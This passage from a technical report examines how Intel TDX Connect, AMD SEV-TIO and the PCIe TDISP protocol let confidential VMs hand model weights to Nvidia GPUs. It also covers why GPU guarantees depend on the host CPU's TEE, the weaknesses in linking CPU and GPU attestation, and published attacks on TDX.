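Intel and AMD both implement the TSM in a component that already protects their CVMs. On Intel servers, this is the TDX module, which works with new circuits in the part of the CPU where PCIe connections end. On AMD servers, it is the security processor, which Asad and colleagues describe as an Arm microcontroller with its own firmware and internal state that the hypervisor cannot read.

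As with the link keys, the hypervisor carries the encrypted SPDM messages between the two managers, and one command can take several rounds. The hypervisor can drop or delay a message, but it cannot read or forge one. The Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (2025) describes the host's role in carrying a CVM's requests as "purely a transport" and places the host kernel outside the CVM's trusted computing base.

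### From unlocked to running

An interface starts in the unlocked state, where the hypervisor can change any setting. In this state, an ordinary virtual machine can use the device, and a CVM can use it through shared memory, but the device cannot access private memory. In Intel's version, the hypervisor first assigns the device to the CVM unlocked because it may not know whether the CVM supports TDISP. The CVM's operating system then discovers that the device supports TDISP and asks the hypervisor to make the device private.

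The hypervisor passes this request to the TSM, which sends the DSM a command to lock the interface. The DSM checks that the current settings meet its security requirements, then freezes every setting that could affect the CVM's data. If the hypervisor tries to change one later, the device either rejects the change or enters the error state. For instance, the hypervisor can no longer divert the CVM's commands by moving the address range where the GPU's registers appear.

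A locked interface cannot use DMA. While the interface is locked, the hypervisor on Intel servers prepares the mappings that will connect the GPU to the CVM's memory. The TDX module keeps these mappings inactive until the CVM accepts them.

The CVM checks the device. If the checks pass, it accepts the mappings and notifies the TSM that it is ready. The hypervisor delivers the message that starts the interface, so it can delay this step, but it cannot give the device access to the CVM's private memory without the CVM's approval. The DSM then moves the interface to the running state, in which the GPU can read and write private memory and its settings stay locked.

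The DSM moves the interface to the error state if someone changes a frozen setting or the device detects a fault that threatens the CVM's data. The interface must then reject trusted requests and keep the data it holds from leaking. Intel leaves the method of notifying the CVM to device makers. To recover, the hypervisor releases the device and binds it again from the beginning.

| State | How the interface enters it | What the device can do | What the hypervisor can still do |
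|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Starts here, and returns here on release | Use shared memory | Change any setting |
| Locked | The hypervisor asks the TSM, and the DSM checks and freezes the settings | Report on itself, without using DMA | Prepare mappings, delay messages, take the device back |
| Running | The CVM accepts the device, and the TSM tells the DSM to start | Use private memory | Delay messages, take the device back |
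| Error | The DSM detects a forbidden change or a fault | Nothing that would expose the CVM's data | Release the device through the TSM |

The hypervisor can take the device back at any time. AMD designed this to work even if the CVM has stopped responding or the card has been removed. TDISP requires the device to erase any private data before it returns to the unlocked state. An operator who reclaims the GPU mid-job therefore interrupts the company's service but does not get the weights.

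A CVM can also request the release itself, but a hostile hypervisor could falsely report that it had released the GPU. If the CVM then reused the memory it had set aside for transfers, the GPU could still read whatever the CVM put there. Intel says CVMs should check the interface's state with the TDX module instead of relying on the hypervisor's report.

### The interface report

A CVM examines three documents before it accepts a device. The first two resemble what the company's verifier already checks for an Nvidia GPU, and TDISP adds the interface report:

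| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Who made the device, and that it has a genuine key | Which firmware it runs |
| Attestation report | Measurements of the firmware and the device's configuration | How the hypervisor has connected the device to this CVM |
| Interface report | Where the interface's registers appear, and the security attributes of each range | Whether the device is genuine |

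The last gap in the attestation report matters because a CVM controls a device by writing to memory addresses that map to the device's registers, and the hypervisor sets up that mapping. AMD points out that the hypervisor could map the address ranges in the wrong order, leave gaps between them or point them at a different device. The CVM's driver might then send the GPU's commands to another card, even though the GPU in the slot was genuine and its firmware up to date. The CVM can detect an incorrect mapping before it sends anything if it compares the interface report with the addresses it received.

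TDISP locks the interface before the CVM reads the report, so the settings in the report are the ones with which the device will run. Without the lock, the hypervisor could configure the GPU correctly, let the CVM read an accurate report, and then move the register ranges. The report would still be authentic, but it would be out of date, and the comparison would be worthless. If the settings change during the examination, the interface enters the error state.

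#### How the CVM knows that the reports are authentic

On Intel servers, the untrusted hypervisor delivers the reports. The TDX module keeps a SHA-384 hash of the device's attestation data and another of the interface report. The CVM hashes what it receives and has the module compare the results with the stored hashes, which reveals any alteration in transit. On AMD servers, the CVM obtains the documents through the security processor, which has an encrypted channel to each CVM.

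A genuine report can still be out of date. Intel allows the hypervisor to store the attestation data it collected when it first connected the device and give the same copy to each CVM that asks, but the operator may have changed the firmware since then. A CVM that needs current measurements can send a random number, which the device includes in a newly signed set of measurements.

The device signs the record of this exchange even though the SPDM session already protects it. Intel's reason is that the device's session manager may be less trustworthy than the part that holds the signing key. If session encryption were the only protection, a compromised session manager could forge measurements. With the signature, the verifier has to trust only the device's root of trust, the small component that takes and signs the measurements.

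### How TDX Connect and SEV-TIO open private memory

The IOMMU normally blocks all devices from accessing private memory. Both vendors had to give it a way to identify permitted devices without letting the hypervisor grant that permission.

On Intel platforms, the IOMMU translates packets with a T-bit of 1 using separate tables that the TDX module controls. Once the CVM has accepted the device, the module links the device's entry in those tables to the secure page tables that the CVM's own code uses. The same address therefore leads to the same page for the GPU and the CPU, and the hypervisor cannot redirect the GPU to a different one.

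AMD lets the hypervisor manage the page tables but checks the translations they produce. Each entry in its new secure device table records which CVM owns a given interface. The security processor writes this table, which the hypervisor cannot modify. When a request arrives, the IOMMU looks up the owner, translates the address, and checks the reverse map table just as the CPU would for code running in that CVM. The check fails if the hypervisor has mapped the address to a page that belongs to a different owner. The table entry gives the GPU an identity tied to a particular CVM, which it lacked in the ordinary design.

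| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO |
|---|---|---|
| TSM | TDX module, with the CPU's PCIe hardware | Security processor |
| Where the host records the device's owner | Trusted translation tables | Secure device table |
| Protection against a redirected address | Device and CPU share the CVM's secure page tables | IOMMU checks the reverse map table |
| Acceptance of register addresses | CVM accepts them, and the TDX module checks the mapping | Security processor sets the acceptance mark at the CVM's request |
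| Removal of old translations | Hypervisor requests it, and the TDX module confirms it | CVM sends the command directly to the IOMMU |

The IOMMU caches recent address translations to save time. If the CVM gives up a page and the hypervisor assigns it to another customer, an old translation left in the cache could let the company's GPU write to that customer's memory.

Intel's TDX module prevents this in four steps:

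1. The hypervisor asks the module to block the page, and the module notes when it did so.
2. The module counts the IOMMUs that serve the CVM's devices, since each may hold an old translation.
3. The hypervisor requests a clearing operation for each IOMMU, and the module lowers the count as each one finishes.
4. The module allows the hypervisor to remove the page only after all of them have finished.

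AMD instead requires the CVM to use a virtual IOMMU, a direct interface to the hardware's command queue. Without it, the hypervisor would relay the CVM's commands and could falsely report that they had been carried out. A hostile hypervisor could also offer a fake interface, so the CVM has to verify the virtual IOMMU in much the same way as a device.

Direct access also limits how the operator can manage memory. While a device belongs to an Intel CVM, the TDX module prevents the hypervisor from blocking the CVM's private pages, because the device might access them at any time. The CVM must explicitly release a page before converting it to shared memory.

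### One block of weights on the direct path

TDISP protects a device's connection to the CVM but does nothing for data on a disk, as Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-STORE*, point out. The weights would still arrive from storage in encrypted form, and software in the CVM would still have to decrypt them once. From there, the path through a GPU that supported TDISP would look like this:

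1. The decrypted block is in the CVM's private memory.
2. The driver gives the GPU the block's address by writing to the GPU's registers. This command crosses the encrypted link as trusted traffic.
3. The GPU sends a read request with a T-bit of 1.
4. The root port checks the request and passes it to the IOMMU with the T-bit intact.
5. The IOMMU confirms that this GPU belongs to this CVM and translates the address.
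6. The memory controller decrypts the block with the CVM's key, and the root port encrypts it again for the link.
7. The GPU's port checks and decrypts the block, and the GPU stores it in the compute protected region.

Intel and AMD specify the host's half of this path. The last step assumes that Nvidia would keep the protected region it uses now.

Hardware does all the encryption on this path, and the block never appears in shared memory. The driver could also keep its commands and queues in private memory, which would hide the message headers and queue positions that Gu and colleagues were able to read from the hypervisor on an H100.

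### What a faulty GPU could reach

The shorter path requires the company to trust more hardware. A flaw in the root port, which handles only ciphertext when the driver uses a bounce buffer, could now expose the weights. The TSM adds less to what the company must trust, because it runs in the TDX module or the security processor, which already protects the CVM. But that component now also manages link keys, device states and DMA permissions, and an error in managing any of them could expose private memory.

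The larger change is in what a compromised GPU can reach. Under the current design, it can already leak the weights and falsify the results because it has to hold them in plaintext, but it cannot read anything the driver leaves in private memory. Once the CVM accepts the GPU for direct access, the same compromise could let an attacker read encryption keys or prompts that the CVM had not yet sent to the GPU. The attacker might also overwrite the CVM's own code, which AMD's launch measurement would not reveal.

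The CVM can examine the device and reject a counterfeit GPU or one with outdated firmware, but it cannot rule out an undiscovered bug in a genuine GPU with current firmware.

Both designs allow a CVM to limit the damage. An AMD CVM can divide itself into privilege levels, and the secure device table records the level at which the GPU operates. The IOMMU can then block the GPU from accessing pages that the CVM reserves for a higher level. An Intel CVM can contain smaller virtual machines, each with its own secure page tables, and can assign the GPU to one of them. The company could keep keys in a part of the CVM that the GPU cannot access, but it would have to design its software around this division.

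Intel also restricts a PCIe feature called Address Translation Services, which lets a device store address translations and send already translated addresses. A faulty device could use this to request memory it should not access. The TDX module may allow the feature for devices built into the CPU but refuse it for external ones, such as GPU cards, unless the platform has a further access check.

Giving the GPU access to private memory is easiest to justify for a CVM that does little except run one model, because the GPU already holds the most valuable data. A CVM that also stores signing keys or several customers' records would expose more to a compromised GPU. Under TDISP, the CVM can decline the device's request for private access and keep using shared memory.

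### On paper, in silicon and in use

Processor support for TDISP is ahead of software support. Intel says its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, and AMD lists trusted I/O through TDISP among the features of its EPYC 9005 series. In 2025, Intel expected that operating systems and devices would probably be ready later that year, but this was too optimistic.

| | On paper | In silicon | In software |
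|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX Connect | Architecture published; guest-hypervisor interface still a draft in February 2026 | Xeon 6 | Linux link encryption under review in July 2026 |
| AMD SEV-TIO | Firmware interface still a "technical preview" in July 2025 | EPYC 9005 | Linux link encryption merged; guest acceptance posted as patches in February 2026 |
| Nvidia GPUs | Direct access described in Nvidia's white paper | Support planned for Blackwell | Driver 590 documented only staging |

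The entries for unfinished documents come from Intel (2026), a draft covering the calls between a CVM and its hypervisor, and from AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025). Such drafts can change, so it is risky for others to build products on them.

#### Linux

Linux developers divided the work into four phases. Kardashevskiy (2026), a developer at AMD, lists them in a set of patches. The first encrypts the link from the host's side. The second lets a CVM lock and accept a device and read its interface report. The third connects private memory and registers, and the fourth adds checks of the device's certificates and measurements.

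Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, completed the first phase for AMD. Williams (2025), an Intel developer who posted the common code, had targeted link encryption "without confidential device-assignment" for that version. The kernel's merge message records approval for changes to AMD's security-processor and IOMMU drivers. Xu aimed Intel's equivalent patches of March 2026 at Linux 7.1, calling the schedule "quite aggressive", and Tng (2026) was still commenting on one of them in July.

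Kardashevskiy's patches cover the second phase on AMD. Linux normally makes every device in a CVM use shared memory, and the patches lift this restriction for a device the CVM has accepted. A later phase checks certificates and measurements, so anyone who used the patches alone would have to verify the device by other means. *coco/TSM*, an April 2026 patch series for Arm processors, instead enables DMA only after attestation succeeds.

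Developers have made private DMA work on real processors in tests. Intel's *Host side (KVM/VFIO/IOMMUFD) support for TDISP using TSM* reported in May 2025 that trusted DMA had passed an engineering test, using patches that Intel had not published. In April 2026, Kardashevskiy reported DMA to both private and shared memory on AMD, using an unfinished version of the kernel and "some little hacks". Neither result came with software that customers could install.

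The common TDISP file in the fifth test version of Linux 7.2 had not changed since November 2025. It had functions for binding a device to a CVM and for passing on the CVM's requests. The guest-side code that Williams proposed in 2025, and tested only with an emulated device, would have added hundreds of lines to the same file, so Linux had evidently not adopted it by then. *Linux 7.4-rc2* (Torvalds, 2026) announced a test version of Linux 7.4 on 8 November, and either that release or Linux 7.3 may have made progress towards adding the missing parts.

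#### Blackwell, Rubin and cloud services

Even with a finished kernel, Nvidia's GPU must support TDISP, and Nvidia's driver would have to stop using the bounce buffers it manages itself. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that any PCIe switch between the GPU and the CPU must let IDE traffic through.

Intel wrote in 2025 that Nvidia planned to support trusted device assignment on Blackwell, which suggests that the hardware supports it. However, driver version 590 still used bounce buffers, and customers cannot use direct access until Nvidia releases the software.

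It is less clear whether a Rubin GPU can use TDISP with an Intel or AMD host, because Nvidia's promise of a single security domain covers a rack with Nvidia's own Vera CPUs.

In October 2026, Sommer and colleagues described TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available", so trials or small deployments may exist. A company that rents a confidential Blackwell GPU at the end of 2026 should expect its model weights to travel through a bounce buffer unless the provider can show that the CPU, GPU, driver and guest kernel all support direct access.

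## Which GPU guarantees depend on the host processor

A GPU in confidential mode protects the company's weights once they enter its protected memory. Before that point, and whenever data leave the GPU, the company relies on the CVM and therefore on SEV-SNP or TDX. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation service, the GPU's TEE relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data and computations that pass between them.

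The argument for this dependence has four premises:

1. The CVM holds the company's data in plaintext, along with the session keys for the link to the GPU.
2. The driver in the CVM sets up the GPU and submits its work.
3. The GPU accepts commands and requests for data from any party that holds the session keys.
4. The GPU cannot distinguish a genuine CVM from an imitation.

If the first three are true, an attacker who takes over the CVM can read the weights and falsify the results, even though the GPU is genuine and its firewalls work. Gu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a compromised CVM. If the fourth is also true, the operator could connect the GPU to software that never had the CPU's protection, and the GPU would work as it does with a real CVM. Below, "false host" means either a CVM that an attacker controls or ordinary software that imitates one.

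### What the CVM and its driver control

The confidential virtual machine (CVM) holds the model's weights in plaintext because it has to decrypt them before the driver can encrypt them again for the GPU. Users' prompts and the model's answers also pass through the CVM. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the protection of data in the CVM to the CPU vendors. An attacker who defeats that protection can read the data without attacking the GPU.

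Erasing the weights from the CVM after loading them would help only partly, because the session keys remain in its private memory. An operator who had recorded the encrypted transfer and later obtained those keys could decrypt the recording. Key rotation would limit how much the operator could decrypt if the driver erased the old keys.

As a precaution, NVIDIA's driver can export the session's master secret only once and then clears it from the SPDM software's memory, according to *SPDM Object Module*, a file in the driver's source code. The driver still needs the working keys for as long as it exchanges data with the GPU.

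The driver also controls what the GPU runs. It can't load altered firmware, because the GPU checks Nvidia's signatures, but Nvidia does not sign its customers' programs. The driver and the CUDA library give the GPU a program, its inputs and the instructions for copying out the results. If a false host submits a different program or changes a few of the weights, the GPU will correctly execute what it receives, so the answer it returns will be wrong.

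The GPU's attestation report would not reveal such a driver. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of TDX with an H100 by the security firm CENSUS, found that the report covers the GPU's start-up firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. The report includes a driver version, but a modified driver could load genuine firmware and still interfere with the session keys or the encryption.

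CENSUS recommends checking the driver with mechanisms on the CPU's side, such as Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which records hashes of files as the system loads them, and dm-verity, which checks a disk's contents against a known hash. The CPU's attestation report has to cover the result, or a remote customer has no reason to believe it.

The premise about session keys follows from how the link works. According to an answer in the Nvidia forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, every boot command after the SPDM set-up travels encrypted, so "pretty much everything relies on SPDM". A valid authentication tag shows that the sender had the right key, but not whether the sender keeps that key in encrypted memory or on an ordinary machine.

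The copy engines use the same keys to encrypt whatever leaves the compute protected region. The driver also holds these keys, because the company needs to get its results back. A false host can therefore request the weights through the copy engines and decrypt them. The PCIe firewall does not prevent this, because it is designed to block direct access by the host and leave the encrypted route open.

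### Whether the GPU authenticates the host

In an SPDM session, the GPU signs the key exchange and the driver can check that signature. Version 1.3.2 of the SPDM standard, published by the industry body DMTF, also includes mutual authentication, which lets the GPU authenticate the driver, but a product can comply with the standard without using every feature in it.

In the 2024 revision of NVIDIA's driver file, a block of code that only some builds include fetches a certificate chain for the driver "for mutual authentication process" and chooses an algorithm for the driver's signature. In those builds, set-up fails if the driver cannot obtain a certificate. NVIDIA therefore at least prepared for the driver to identify itself to the GPU.

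The file does not show who issued that certificate or whether the GPU would reject a driver without one. The certificate would help identify a genuine CVM only if its private key were unavailable outside genuine CVMs. A key that came with the driver would not meet this condition, because anyone can download the driver and run it on an unprotected machine.

The GPU would have to check an attestation report from the CPU, or a key that such a report covers, to recognize a genuine CVM. The file contains no request for either. It also rules out pre-shared-key sessions, so neither the CPU maker nor the company could prove the host's identity with a secret placed at both ends in advance. In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction of the start-up process, software in the CVM verifies the GPU, but no step lets the GPU verify the CVM.

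Nvidia's plans for Rubin support the same conclusion. In its "confidential bare metal" arrangement, customers run their work without a CVM, so Rubin GPUs must be able to accept a driver that no host TEE protects. For Hopper and Blackwell, the documents and code make the fourth premise very likely but don't prove it.

Host authentication would also provide only limited protection. A GPU that required a CPU report could reject ordinary software imitating a CVM, but it would still accept a genuine CVM that an attacker had taken over after it started, because that CVM would have valid credentials. The GPU would also need information about which software the company expects in the CVM, and the company's key server already has that information. The lack of host authentication is therefore most dangerous for a customer who checks only the GPU's report.

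The driver's own check of the GPU is also weak at this stage. In NVIDIA's code, the function that should validate the GPU's certificate chain always returns success. According to a comment in the code, the verifier is responsible for this validation, and the empty check avoids compatibility problems. The key exchange also omits a summary of the GPU's firmware measurements.

The driver can open an encrypted session before anyone has confirmed that a genuine GPU is at the other end. This is safe if the CVM sends no secrets until the verifier has finished.

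### Who sets the ready state

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds. The ready state is supposed to enforce that order, but according to NVIDIA's instructions for its attestation software, a successful check does not set the state automatically. The user or the control software has to set it.

Software on the host side therefore makes the decision. If the CVM runs Nvidia's local verifier with its default policy, applications can use the GPU only after a successful check.

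CENSUS had to set the state from inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) after every restart, and found that the GPU's attestation report does not include it. CENSUS still considered it a practical safeguard because it blocks work until someone has set up the environment. This can prevent an honest CVM from using the GPU too early by mistake, but a false host can set the state itself.

### Seven guarantees with a false host

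The consequences of a false host differ from one guarantee to another. Some of the GPU's protections work without any help from the CVM, and others exist only because an honest CVM does its part:

| Guarantee | What enforces it | With a false host |
|---|---|---|
| The device is a genuine Nvidia GPU | The GPU's fused key, Nvidia's certificates and the verifier | Holds, but the company's data may go somewhere else |
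| The GPU runs only signed firmware | The GPU's boot code and security processors | Holds |
| GPU memory is closed to the host | The GPU's firewalls and copy engines | Holds against the rest of the server; fails against the false host, which can request data through the copy engines |
| Nobody can read or alter traffic on the link | The driver and the GPU, using shared session keys | Fails, because the false host has the keys |
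| The GPU runs the right program on the right data | Software in the CVM, which the CPU measures | Fails |
| The GPU erases data after use | The GPU's reset at the end of a session; the driver's commands during it | Holds at the reset; fails during the session |
| The CPU and GPU reports together describe one protected system | The CPU's attestation, software in the CVM and the verifier | Fails |

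The guarantees that hold concern the GPU itself, and they limit the damage. A false host cannot install its own firmware in the GPU or forge the GPU's signature. The reset protects the next customer whether or not the previous host was honest. The company could later return to the same GPU with a sound CVM, although it could not take back any weights that the false host had already copied.

The company rented a confidential GPU to keep the weights secret and get correct answers from them. Both guarantees fail unless the host is trustworthy from start to finish, because a valid GPU report cannot make up for a false one from the CPU.

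### Why two valid reports do not prove one machine

Suppose the company's key server receives two current, correctly signed attestation reports, one for the CVM and one for the GPU. Neither report identifies the other device, so the reports could come from different servers.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) describes this kind of weakness in CVMs. A CVM's report certifies what code is running but not where, so an attacker can combine valid reports from several machines to make an unprotected system look trustworthy. The paper calls this a proxy attack, and the reports used in it are also called relayed reports. The remedy it proposes is to tie a CVM's report to evidence from a security chip that the cloud provider vouches for.

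The same weakness can arise between a CPU and a GPU. An operator could present a CPU report from one server and a GPU report from another while running the company's model on a third, unprotected machine. Every signature would be valid, but the verifier would not have established that the reported devices were the ones that would receive the weights.

#### What a nonce proves

A nonce is a random number that a verifier sends for the device to include in its signed report. Because nobody could have predicted the nonce, the device must have signed the report after the verifier chose it, so the operator cannot reuse an old report.

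A nonce does not identify the machine that requested the report. Anyone with access to a confidential GPU can give it a nonce, including one that a customer chose for a different machine. The operator could therefore forward the company's nonce to a GPU elsewhere and return a report that was both genuine and fresh. Using one nonce for the CPU and the GPU has the same limitation:

| Evidence | What the company learns | What remains open |
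|---|---|---|
| Its nonce in the GPU's report | The GPU signed the report recently | Which host controls the GPU |
| The same nonce in both reports | Both devices answered the same request | Whether they are connected |
| A hash of a public key in the CPU's report | The measured CVM supplied the key that the company will use | Which GPU the CVM uses |
| The CVM's confirmation that it checked the GPU in its own SPDM session | The CVM's keys lead to a genuine GPU | Whether the CVM is telling the truth |

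#### How a GPU report can belong to a particular CVM

The CVM can provide a sound link between the report and the GPU. According to the forum answer on SPDM, the Verifier also uses SPDM to authenticate the GPU and assess its measurements after the GPU has started. An honest driver can therefore connect the report to the GPU with which it shares keys.

Let *K* be the CVM's public key and *M* the measurement of its software. The company can then reason as follows:

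1. The CPU's report contains *M* and a hash of *K*, so software with measurement *M* holds the private key for *K*.
2. The company has examined that software, which sends data to a GPU only after checking a report from that GPU in the same SPDM session.
3. Data that the company encrypts with *K* can therefore reach only that software and a GPU that passed its check.

If the CPU's report is true and the software works correctly, the operator gains nothing by relaying a GPU report. The CVM encrypts the weights with keys it shares with the GPU it checked. Even if that GPU were in another server, connected over an extended link, the machines in between would carry only ciphertext.

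The first step of the argument depends on the CPU. An attacker with a stolen CPU attestation key could sign a report that combined the expected *M* with the attacker's own *K*. The company would then encrypt its secrets for the attacker, and a genuine GPU report would make the false system more convincing. The GPU signs *K* or *M* only if a verifier puts them in the nonce, and even then a false host could copy the nonce and avoid detection.

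Serial numbers could also link a GPU to its host CPU. Rezabek and colleagues note that an Intel report contains an identifier unique to the CPU, and the GPU's certificate identifies the individual GPU. A customer could compare the two with a list of which GPU is in which server. But the operator would normally supply that list, so it would be of little use to a customer who distrusts the operator.

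### Linking TDX and an H100 on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried to connect the two reports on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel CPUs and H100 GPUs, and published its results in April 2025. Intel's service for attesting a CVM and its GPU together did not work on those machines because of compatibility problems, so the team linked the reports manually.

A server program in the CVM handled both attestations, and a client elsewhere played the part of the customer:

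1. The client sends a nonce. The server creates a key pair and a certificate, then obtains a TDX quote that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
2. The client checks Intel's signature, the software measurements, the nonce and the hash.
3. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
4. The server generates a second nonce for the GPU. It checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, is not in developer mode and is ready, then has it attested.
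5. The server returns a signed token from Nvidia's remote attestation service. The client validates the token and compares its claims with a policy.
6. The client uploads its work through the same server.

The certificate hash shows the client that the encrypted connection ends at the server that produced the quote, so an operator cannot pass on a quote from a genuine CVM and send the client's upload to another machine. The client then learns about the GPU through software that the CPU has measured.

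The second nonce is a weaker part of the design because the server chooses it. The client therefore cannot independently verify that the GPU report is fresh, and a dishonest host could supply an old token. If the client chose the GPU's nonce too, it could rule out old reports, but it would still rely on the server to show that the report came from the GPU in use.

#### How much the CPU's report covered

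The link is only as reliable as the measurements it depends on. TDX gives a CVM one register to measure its starting firmware and four to measure software that loads later. In a separate test, CENSUS built an Ubuntu image that combined the kernel, its initial file system and its start-up options in a single file, then compared the expected measurements with those in the quote.

| Component | Could an outsider check the measurement? |
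|---|---|
| Kernel and start-up file system | Yes, the values matched exactly |
| The CVM's virtual firmware | Partly; Google's tool reproduced the value, but Google did not publish the source code |
| Intel's TDX module | No, Intel offered no way to rebuild it and compare the hash |
| Intel's program that signs quotes | Yes, the team rebuilt it from source and the hashes matched |

At least one of the later registers remained at zero. According to Rezabek and colleagues, that register is for the integrity of applications and other software outside the kernel. CENSUS also installed the GPU's drivers with a script when the virtual machine first started. If the machine with the GPU used the registers in the same way, its quote would not have covered the driver that held the GPU's session keys. Building the driver into a measured image would allow the quote to cover it.

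The study also shows how far the company must trust Intel when it uses an Nvidia GPU. Intel's certification service can derive the private key that certifies a machine's attestation key. CENSUS point out that Intel could therefore sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain. They consider this unlikely, but a customer could not detect the alteration by checking signatures.

### What combined verification and TDISP add

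Intel's attestation service can verify a GPU alone or together with the CPU's TEE. For the GPU alone, software on the machine generates a nonce, collects the evidence and sends it to Intel. Intel forwards the evidence to Nvidia's service, which judges the GPU. Intel then verifies the certificate for Nvidia's token and copies the claims into a token of its own.

Intel calls the combined check more secure. It lets a key server withhold the weights unless both devices pass, rather than mistakenly accept a GPU report alone. But putting both sets of claims in one token does not link the devices. That link still depends on how the CVM's software collected the GPU's evidence and whether the token refers to the key the company will use.

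A verification service is another party the customer must trust. CENSUS warns that a customer who accepts the service's token without comparing it with the original quote moves the root of trust from the hardware to the service. During its tests, CENSUS found a bug, which it reported to Intel and cites as evidence that the risk is more than theoretical. The customer still has to check the token's signature, the nonce and the measurements.

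TDISP connects the GPU to the CVM more strongly, because the TEE security manager binds the GPU to one CVM and the host's hardware enforces that binding. The driver's session is no longer the only way to establish which GPU the CVM is using.

This connection depends even more directly on the host processor. If an attacker controlled the security manager, the CVM could accept a false device or send its data to the wrong one. The remote company would still learn about the GPU through the CVM, and only the CPU can attest that the CVM is trustworthy.

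### Whether the dependence is necessary

In Nvidia's design, software in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) holds the keys and decides what the GPU runs. Researchers have assigned these tasks differently in three other designs. Of these, HIX requires the most trust in the host CPU, Graviton requires less, and a design for Graphcore's AI chips requires the least.

HIX (2019) relies on the host processor the most. It puts the GPU's driver in an enclave, a small TEE for a single program, and changes the CPU and the PCIe connection so that only this enclave can control the GPU. The GPU needs no new hardware, so customers could have kept their existing cards. But all the isolation comes from the host, so a flaw in the CPU's protection would expose everything. The prototype ran a set of standard GPU benchmarks about 26% slower on average.

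Graviton (2018) moved part of the protection into the GPU. The GPU's command processor checked requests from the untrusted driver so that a hostile driver could not give one program access to another's memory. The customer's application and the CUDA library would run in a CPU enclave, encrypt the data and exchange keys with the GPU.

An enclave is a much smaller trusted base than a confidential VM with a complete operating system and driver. If the enclave failed, a company's model weights would still be exposed, because the plaintext and the keys would be inside it. Developers would also have to adapt their applications to run in an enclave and use a modified CUDA library. "Graviton: Trusted Execution Environments on GPUs" reports a slowdown of 17 to 33% in emulation, mostly from encryption.

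Nvidia's approach requires the customer to trust more software but change less of it. The driver, operating system and application all run in the CVM, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say the aim is to run existing code unchanged. A flaw in any privileged part of that software can expose the GPU's data, even if SEV-SNP or TDX works perfectly.

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, a 2023 paper by Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, shows that an accelerator can do without a host TEE. It describes extensions to Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), a machine-learning chip. The owners of the model and data verify the accelerator itself and give their keys to its security hardware. The host stores and forwards ciphertext, which the accelerator decrypts on the chip. An attacker who controlled the host could stop the job but could not read the data.

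The design depends on a compiler preparing the IPU's whole job in advance, including the order in which the chip will read its data. The owners can therefore approve one fixed program, and the host has no secret decisions to make while that program runs. In tests on a development board, the extensions slowed standard training jobs by less than 5%.

| Design | What the customer must trust on the host | What the customer gives up |
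|---|---|---|
| HIX | The modified CPU and PCIe connection, and an enclave with the driver | Existing CPUs and protection from physical attacks on the link |
| Graviton | The CPU's TEE, and an enclave with the application and CUDA library | Unmodified applications |
| Nvidia's confidential mode | The CPU's TEE and the privileged software in the CVM | A small trusted base |
| Graphcore's extensions | Nothing, for secrecy and integrity | The freedom to direct the job from the host while it runs |

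That last restriction would be hard for a language-model service to meet. Its host CPU receives prompts at unpredictable times, converts text into tokens, groups requests and submits work to the GPU for each new token. To keep the host out of the trusted area, users' devices would have to encrypt prompts for the accelerator, and the accelerator would have to take over much of the scheduling. Training on data its owners have prepared in advance fits the design better.

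Gu and colleagues note that researchers can usually change the hardware of other accelerators more freely than that of commercial GPUs. Those who work with unmodified GPUs have to use software, which can make the GPU's guarantees depend on the host processor. SAGE (2023), for example, uses an Intel enclave on the CPU to verify what the GPU is running.

The company could not adopt Graphcore's arrangement on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU by changing its own software, because Nvidia's firmware relies on a driver on the host to hold the session keys. But it can reduce the amount of host software it has to trust by running only a measured driver and the program that serves the model in the CVM. This gives an attacker fewer ways in than a general-purpose server would, though the company still has to trust the host processor.

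## What breaks when the host processor's protection fails

Researchers have broken both SEV-SNP and TDX several times, most recently in November 2026. Because the GPU obeys whoever holds the CVM's session keys, a break in the host reaches the GPU as well. How much the company loses depends on whether the attacker can read the CVM's private memory, alter its memory or execution, or sign attestation reports with the CPU's key:

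| What the attacker can do | Weights | Running program | Remote verifier | What TDISP changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read private memory | Exposed | Intact in the CVM, but the attacker could forge traffic to the GPU | Receives a true report | The link keys are outside the CVM's memory |
| Alter memory or execution | Exposed if the attacker makes the CVM give them up | Under the attacker's control on both CPU and GPU | Receives a report that is out of date or false | The attacker might also misdirect the GPU's DMA |
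| Sign attestation reports | Go to the attacker at the next release | Whatever the attacker chooses to run | Accepts a CVM that does not exist | Nothing the verifier can rely on |

### When the operator can read private memory

An operator who can read the CVM's private pages but not change them can read the weights in plaintext while the driver loads them. If the CVM has already erased the weights, the operator can look for keys instead. The CVM's private key decrypts the message in which the key server sent the weights' key, and the operator, who runs the network, may have kept a copy of that message. The session keys decrypt any recording of the transfer through the bounce buffer.

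The session keys also let the operator write to the GPU. AES-GCM uses one key both to create and to check a message, so anyone who reads the key can produce valid messages. An operator who also knew the current message count could replace the driver's message in the bounce buffer, and the GPU would accept it. A flaw that only leaks data from the host could therefore let the operator change the weights or the program on the GPU. None of the attacks described below made such changes.

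The verifier would see nothing wrong, because the CPU's report correctly identifies software that is still running as the company intended.

With TDISP, the weights would still pass through private memory in plaintext, where the operator could read them. But the TEE security manager and the root port hold the link keys, so reading the CVM's pages would not let the operator decrypt a recording of the link or forge packets on it.

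#### A flaw in TDX and a leak in AMD's processors

Google engineers reviewed the TDX module with Intel in 2025 and found five vulnerabilities (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*). Google highlighted CVE-2025-30513, which affected CVMs that allow live migration, the process of moving a running virtual machine to another server. A malicious host could switch such a CVM into debug mode during the move. The researchers found that "the entire decrypted TD state is accessible from the host" (quoted in CRN's *Intel*; TD is Intel's name for a CVM).

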